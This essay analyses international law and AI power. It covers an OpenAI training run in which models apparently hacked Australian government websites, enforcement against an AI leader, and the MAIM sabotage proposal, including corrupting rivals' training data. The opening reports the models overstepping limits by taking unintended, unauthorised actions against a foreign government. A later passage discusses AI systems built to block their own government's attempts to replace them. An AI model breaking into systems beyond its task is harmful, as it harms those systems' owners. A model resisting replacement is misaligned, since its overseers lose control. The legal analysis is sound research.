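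OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend. It apologised for the breach and for its handling of it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reported that the company also promised money for Australian cyber defences. The American government does not appear to have commented publicly. Australian ministers directed their public complaints at OpenAI and did not accuse the United States of breaking international law.

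That fits the rules on attribution. In *Case studies on the application of international law in cyberspace*, Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) imagines one state's defence department disabling another state's tax office, and the department's acts count as the state's. OpenAI is a private company, and nothing suggests that American officials directed this training run. The table compares the incident with a hypothetical version in which an American government agency ran the same model.

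| Rule | If an American agency had run the model | With OpenAI running it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on force | Not broken, because no one reported any damage or disruption | Not broken, for the same reason |
| Non-intervention | Not broken, because nobody was trying to coerce Australia | Not broken, for the same reason |
| Sovereignty | Broken on the African Union's view and probably on France's, but not on Britain's | Not broken, because OpenAI's act was not an act of the United States |
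| Duty to prevent harm | Adds little, because the agency's act would already be the state's | Probably not broken, because the harm was slight and there is no sign that Washington knew |
| Australian criminal law | State immunity would probably prevent a prosecution | A prosecution is possible, but intention would be hard to prove |

Intention is a problem in the last row because Australia's main offence of unauthorised access requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, even if Buchan can argue that intention does not matter under Article 2(4). Civil claims would be easier. Mallesons, an Australian law firm, says organisations will often be liable for what their AI agents do, including for negligence.

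If a similar model had shut down Medicare payments for a week, Australia would have a much stronger case against OpenAI. Its case against the United States would still depend on what American officials had known and could have prevented. They could credibly plead ignorance of the breach in June 2026, when OpenAI itself had not yet noticed it. That would be harder after another incident, because they now know that a company's training run can break into a foreign government's systems.

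## Who could enforce the prohibition against a state with an overwhelming AI lead?

Probably nobody could force a state with an overwhelming AI lead to give back a country it had taken. Other states have five ways to enforce the prohibition, and each depends on the conqueror having some weakness, such as a need for foreign suppliers. Other states might do better to act before the lead became overwhelming, but the ban on force would then protect the leader from attack.

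### What each means of enforcement needs

The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise war if nine of its fifteen members agree and no permanent member vetoes. A member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement. The United States or China could therefore veto enforcement against itself. After a veto, the General Assembly can recommend that states act, but no state has to comply. The Council also has no army. The Charter's drafters expected members to sign agreements promising it troops, but none did, so it relies on governments that are willing to fight.

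Collective self-defence needs no vote, but the victim and its allies must together be strong enough to drive the conqueror out.

Sanctions hurt only a state that needs other countries' goods, customers or banks. Russia has kept fighting under broad sanctions partly because China and India went on buying its oil. A state that led in AI and whose robots could make most of what it needed would have less to fear from sanctions than Russia has.

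The International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in 1985, during the Nicaragua case, and China has never given one. The Court also depends on the Security Council to enforce its judgments, and in 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with the Nicaragua ruling. The International Criminal Court can try individual leaders for aggression, but it cannot try leaders of non-members such as the United States and China unless the Security Council refers the case.

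Non-recognition denies a conqueror legal title. A state that led in AI and ruled through a friendly local government would claim no title for other states to refuse.

### Why enforcement worked in Kuwait

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the Security Council demanded its withdrawal the same day. Within a week the Council had banned almost all trade with Iraq and declared its annexation of Kuwait void. By December, American intelligence estimated that sanctions had stopped more than 90% of Iraq's imports and 97% of its exports, but Iraqi forces were still in Kuwait. The Council had authorised the use of "all necessary means" if Iraq did not leave by 15 January 1991. After that deadline, a coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks and then drove them out in about 100 hours of ground fighting.

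Iraq had almost every weakness that enforcement requires. The Soviet Union, Iraq's main arms supplier, wanted Western help and voted for the use of force, and China abstained. Iraq exported its oil through pipelines across Turkey and Saudi Arabia, which both countries closed, or on ships that the coalition could stop. Saudi Arabia feared that Iraq would invade it next and let hundreds of thousands of foreign troops gather on its territory. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition lost only a few hundred soldiers.

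The states that enforced the rule had other reasons to act. Kuwait held nearly a tenth of the world's known oil, and allied governments paid most of the American costs. The strong reaction was unusual, since most of the conquests studied in *International Responses to Territorial Conquest* drew no UN condemnation. Iraq had also made its violation unusually clear by openly annexing an entire UN member.

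| Means | What it needs | Iraq in 1990 | A state with an overwhelming AI lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | No veto | No permanent member protected Iraq | The United States and China can each veto |
| Collective self-defence | Comparable strength | The coalition was far stronger | No coalition is strong enough |
| Sanctions | Dependence on foreign markets and suppliers | Iraq could not export its oil | The leader may still need foreign chipmaking equipment |
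| Courts | Consent to jurisdiction | No court ruled on the invasion | The leader can refuse or withdraw consent |
| Non-recognition | A wish for legal title | Iraq claimed Kuwait as a province | The leader may not want title |

A UN commission took a share of Iraq's oil revenue and paid victims about $52 billion for the damage, finishing in 2022. That was possible because Iraq had lost the war and needed the UN's permission to sell its oil.

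### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how a growing lead affects restraint. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. The leader refrains from conquest while

G < C + pS + M

G is what the leader would gain from conquest, C is what it would lose in the fighting, p is the chance of punishment, S is the damage punishment would do, and M is the leader's own aversion to conquest. All except p are in the same arbitrary units.

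| | Small lead | Large lead |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, G | 50 | 50 |
| Cost of fighting, C | 40 | 4 |
| Expected punishment, pS | 50% × 60 = 30 | 10% × 20 = 2 |
| Aversion, M | 20 | 20 |
| Total restraint | 90 | 26 |
| Result | The leader refrains | The leader conquers |

With a small lead, the losses from fighting and the expected punishment add up to 70, so even a leader with no scruples would refrain from conquest. With a large lead they add up to 6, and the leader refrains only if its aversion to conquest is above 44. That aversion does not have to shrink as the lead grows, because it depends on the people who decide, not on their opponents' strength. It could still shrink for other reasons, for example if AI made conquest bloodless.

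A very rich leader might also gain less from conquest. If G fell to 20, the leader with a large lead would refrain. But if it could gain the same 20 by controlling the country without annexing it, and its aversion to doing so were only 5, total restraint would be 11 and the leader would take control.

Doubt about the size of its lead also restrains the leader. If the leader thinks there is a chance q that its lead is small, its expected restraint is 90q + 26(1 − q). This exceeds 50 when q is above 37.5%, so a leader with that much doubt could hold back even if its lead was in fact large.

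### Would the lead really be overwhelming?

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Weisiger (2025) argues that even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose a war, because each side learns to be unpredictable. Germany defeated France in 1940 by attacking through the Ardennes, but the attack might have failed if French and British generals had understood it sooner. AGI might find the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail.

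Speed also has limits. Both sides in Ukraine have answered drones with jamming and netting, and modern firepower destroys equipment so quickly that even a superior army needs constant resupply. Weisiger expects nuclear weapons to keep protecting the states that have them, because hiding a missile is easier than finding it and a single successful launch could do more damage than the attacker could bear. Winning battles would not guarantee political control either, as the United States learned in Iraq and Afghanistan. People might resist an occupier more strongly if they suspected that any message favouring it was AI propaganda.

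These arguments are most convincing for wars between well-armed states. Weisiger himself expects the gap to grow between armies that use AI well and those that do not, and most countries have neither nuclear weapons nor an advanced army. Resupply would also be a weaker constraint if robots could build weapons factories in weeks. Weisiger says that no AGI could reliably get past air gaps, which physically separate important computers from outside networks. Stuxnet did reach isolated machines at Natanz, but only after long preparation, and reaching one target is far from disabling a whole country's defences at once.

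A leading state's dependence on foreign chip suppliers is another reason to doubt that its lead would be overwhelming. Forethought suggests that other countries could threaten to withhold essential chipmaking components unless the leader gave them access to its model weights, the files that make up a trained AI system. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so American companies are exposed to a blockade or invasion of the island.

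Cutting off supplies would work slowly, because the leader would keep the chips it already had. The suppliers would also have to agree to it. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on American protection, so they are more likely to use this leverage against China than against the United States. In November 2026 Japan and South Korea were among nine partners that signed an American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Taiwan and the Netherlands, where ASML is based, are not among the signatories. The declaration calls for joint action against "economic coercion", but a supplier would find it hard to invoke that against the United States, which leads the group.

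### Self-defence before an attack

Rivals who expected a lead to become overwhelming might want to attack while they still could. The prohibition on force would then protect the leader, since a state cannot lawfully bomb another country's laboratories merely because it fears what they will produce.

The usual starting point for self-defence before an attack is the *Caroline* affair. In December 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He added that the response must not be excessive. Britain accepted the test but claimed to have met it. Some lawyers think the wording of Article 51 abolished even this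 narrow right.

Building a powerful AI system does not meet Webster's test, because no attack is about to begin and rivals still have time to negotiate or impose sanctions. The United States and Britain read the requirement of imminence more loosely, allowing a state to use force when it may be the last chance to stop an attack. A rival could argue that it would never get another chance after an intelligence explosion. But even the looser reading requires evidence that the leader is planning an attack, which a data center alone does not provide.

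The closest precedent is Israel's destruction of Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, in an air attack on 7 June 1981. Israel claimed self-defence, arguing that Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. Twelve days later the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the attack. In *Resolution 487 (1981)*, the Council called it a "clear violation" of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. It also recognised every state's right to develop technology and nuclear power for peaceful purposes. The Council imposed no sanctions on Israel.

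A data centre is probably a less lawful target than that reactor, since AI has far more peaceful uses. But Iraq had accepted international inspections, which AI laboratories lack, and the Council noted the inspectors' testimony that the inspections had worked satisfactorily. A leader in AI that wanted the same protection would have a reason to let outsiders inspect its projects.

The Council has since been more tolerant. It did not condemn Israel for bombing a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, or Israel and the United States for bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. This is weak evidence that the law has changed, because the United States can veto any condemnation.

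### A proposal to deter the leader with sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to act early whether or not the law allows it, and they want to make this less dangerous. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive attempt to gain sole dominance in AI. States would threaten to disable a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. They would start with covert hacking and could escalate as far as missile strikes on data centres.

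Hendrycks and Khoja want states to link their threats of sabotage to particular activities, above all fully automated AI research. Rivals would watch one another's projects, and the threat would give them a reason to agree on inspections. Critics at RAND, an American research institute, object that the threat might deter nobody, because a state would lose its programme whether it gave in or was sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because the racing state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres and might choose less alarming research methods.

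Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives rough odds for a case in which the United States leads. It puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence at about 70%. If China did expect this, the paper gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25). These are one researcher's guesses, but they suggest that sabotage is an unreliable way to stop a leader.

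### Would the sabotage be lawful?

The legality of sabotage depends mainly on the method. The table covers cases in which the leading state has not attacked anyone and the Security Council has not authorised any action.

| What rivals might do | Is it force? | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Spy on the project | No | Usually, though the means may break other rules |
| Secretly corrupt its training data | Probably not | Disputed |
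| Destroy chips by hacking their power supply | Yes, on the scale and effects test | No |
| Fire missiles at data centres | Yes | No |
| Threaten openly to do so | It is a threat of force | No |

In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the American lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen ask whether the United States could lawfully sabotage Chinese AI. They conclude that China's AI research is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not claim self-defence. The research would not usually be an unlawful intervention either, which might have justified countermeasures. But they think that American hackers could corrupt Chinese training data without using force, and that this might not be a prohibited intervention, depending on whether the United States meant to dictate China's choices. States that treat sovereignty as a binding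 rule could still object, even if the United States did not accept that rule.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage would be self-defence, because an attempt to gain total dominance is itself coercive and could count as an act of war. Current law does not support this argument, since a state that trains a model on its own territory has not used force against anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change once governments understand the danger, and they compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The law might change, but the leader would have the same wider right of self-defence and could invoke it to sabotage a rival that was catching up.

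MAIM faces another legal difficulty because deterrence requires threats. A state that tells a rival to stop its AI research or suffer sabotage is coercing the rival over a choice of economic and technological policy. That meets the International Court of Justice's test for prohibited intervention, even if the same sabotage without a threat might not. Nuclear deterrence is easier to defend legally because a state can threaten force in response to an armed attack.

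A state whose sabotage stayed below the threshold of force could also plead necessity, which can excuse an unlawful act if it was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The plea might cover sabotage of a project that was about to escape its developers' control. It would not excuse aggression, because aggression breaches a peremptory norm.

### Could new agreements restrain a leader?

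*Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (Carayannis and Draper, 2022) proposes a treaty in which states promise never to declare or wage war on one another, including cyber war and war using AI. It would take effect once 40 states ratified it, and states would bring complaints to the UN. A separate convention would ban the development of AGI or superintelligence as weapons. Carayannis and Draper expect governments to join partly from self-interest and partly to be seen as respectable. They also hope that a superintelligence would take the treaty as evidence of what humanity wants and resist orders to wage war.

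The promise not to wage war would add little to Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, and a leading state with a Security Council veto could block enforcement, just as it can now. The ban on AI weapons is newer, but inspectors would struggle to distinguish a weapon from a commercial system that could also plan a war. Neither the promise nor the ban would stop a leading state from dominating others through growth or persuasion. The hope that treaties would restrain a superintelligence is untested, and what an AI system obeys probably depends much more on how its developers train it than on which treaties exist.

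Forethought's proposal for shared control would instead place the restraint inside the leading project. A coalition of democracies would run the project, so that if one government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Larger countries would have more votes, but each country's number would be fixed so that no member could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. The arrangement would be temporary, as it was for the satellite organisation Intelsat, and members would renegotiate it after a set number of years.

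Shared control could work before any state had a decisive advantage, while other restraints were still strong. But partners would need physical control of part of the project, such as data centres on their own territory. Otherwise the host government could expel them and keep the machines. Countries outside the coalition might be less safe than before. If its members controlled the whole chip supply chain, outsiders could no longer threaten to withhold components. Forethought is also reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power. The members might restrain one another while leaving other countries exposed, as the European empires did before 1914.

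Other states would therefore want assurances about their sovereignty. Delaney doubts that anything the United States promised before gaining a decisive advantage could bind it afterwards. Ukraine's experience supports that doubt. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia, the United States and Britain pledged to respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea twenty years later.

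A state's promise is more believable if the state gives up little by keeping it. Delaney points out that a state with a decisive advantage could be sure of winning a war and still lose a lot by fighting it. Subduing China could divert resources from economic growth and end profitable trade, and any surviving Chinese missiles could threaten American cities. Forethought also wants outsiders to receive major benefits from AGI, which would give them less reason to attack the project.

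Delaney's most original suggestion is to build the assurance into the AI systems themselves. The rules that govern American models could forbid them to help overthrow foreign governments and require them to block any attempt to build an AI without this safeguard. In the illustrative model, this would work like a high aversion, because it would not depend on anyone else's strength. Other countries would need a way to check that the systems followed the rule, and a ban on overthrowing governments would not prevent less overt kinds of control. The suggestion also conflicts with a common aim of AI safety, because people would no longer fully control a system that blocks its own government's attempts to replace it. Delaney thinks the United States may be unwilling to constrain itself that much.

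### What governments had agreed by December 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), closely match, although the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". In November the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA reported in mid-November that the incident channel was not yet working.

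Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. China's state news agency described Xi's position more vaguely, as a call to keep AI under human control. Either version could prevent an accidental war, but a human leader could still order a conquest.

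The UN has created a scientific panel on AI and a forum where governments discuss how to govern it, but neither body can impose rules on a state. *Solutions for frontier AI safety* dates the panel's preliminary report to 1 July 2026 and the forum's first session, in Geneva, to the following week.

None of these agreements restricts what an AI leader may do to other countries. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI, so he is unlikely to accept limits on how the United States uses that lead.
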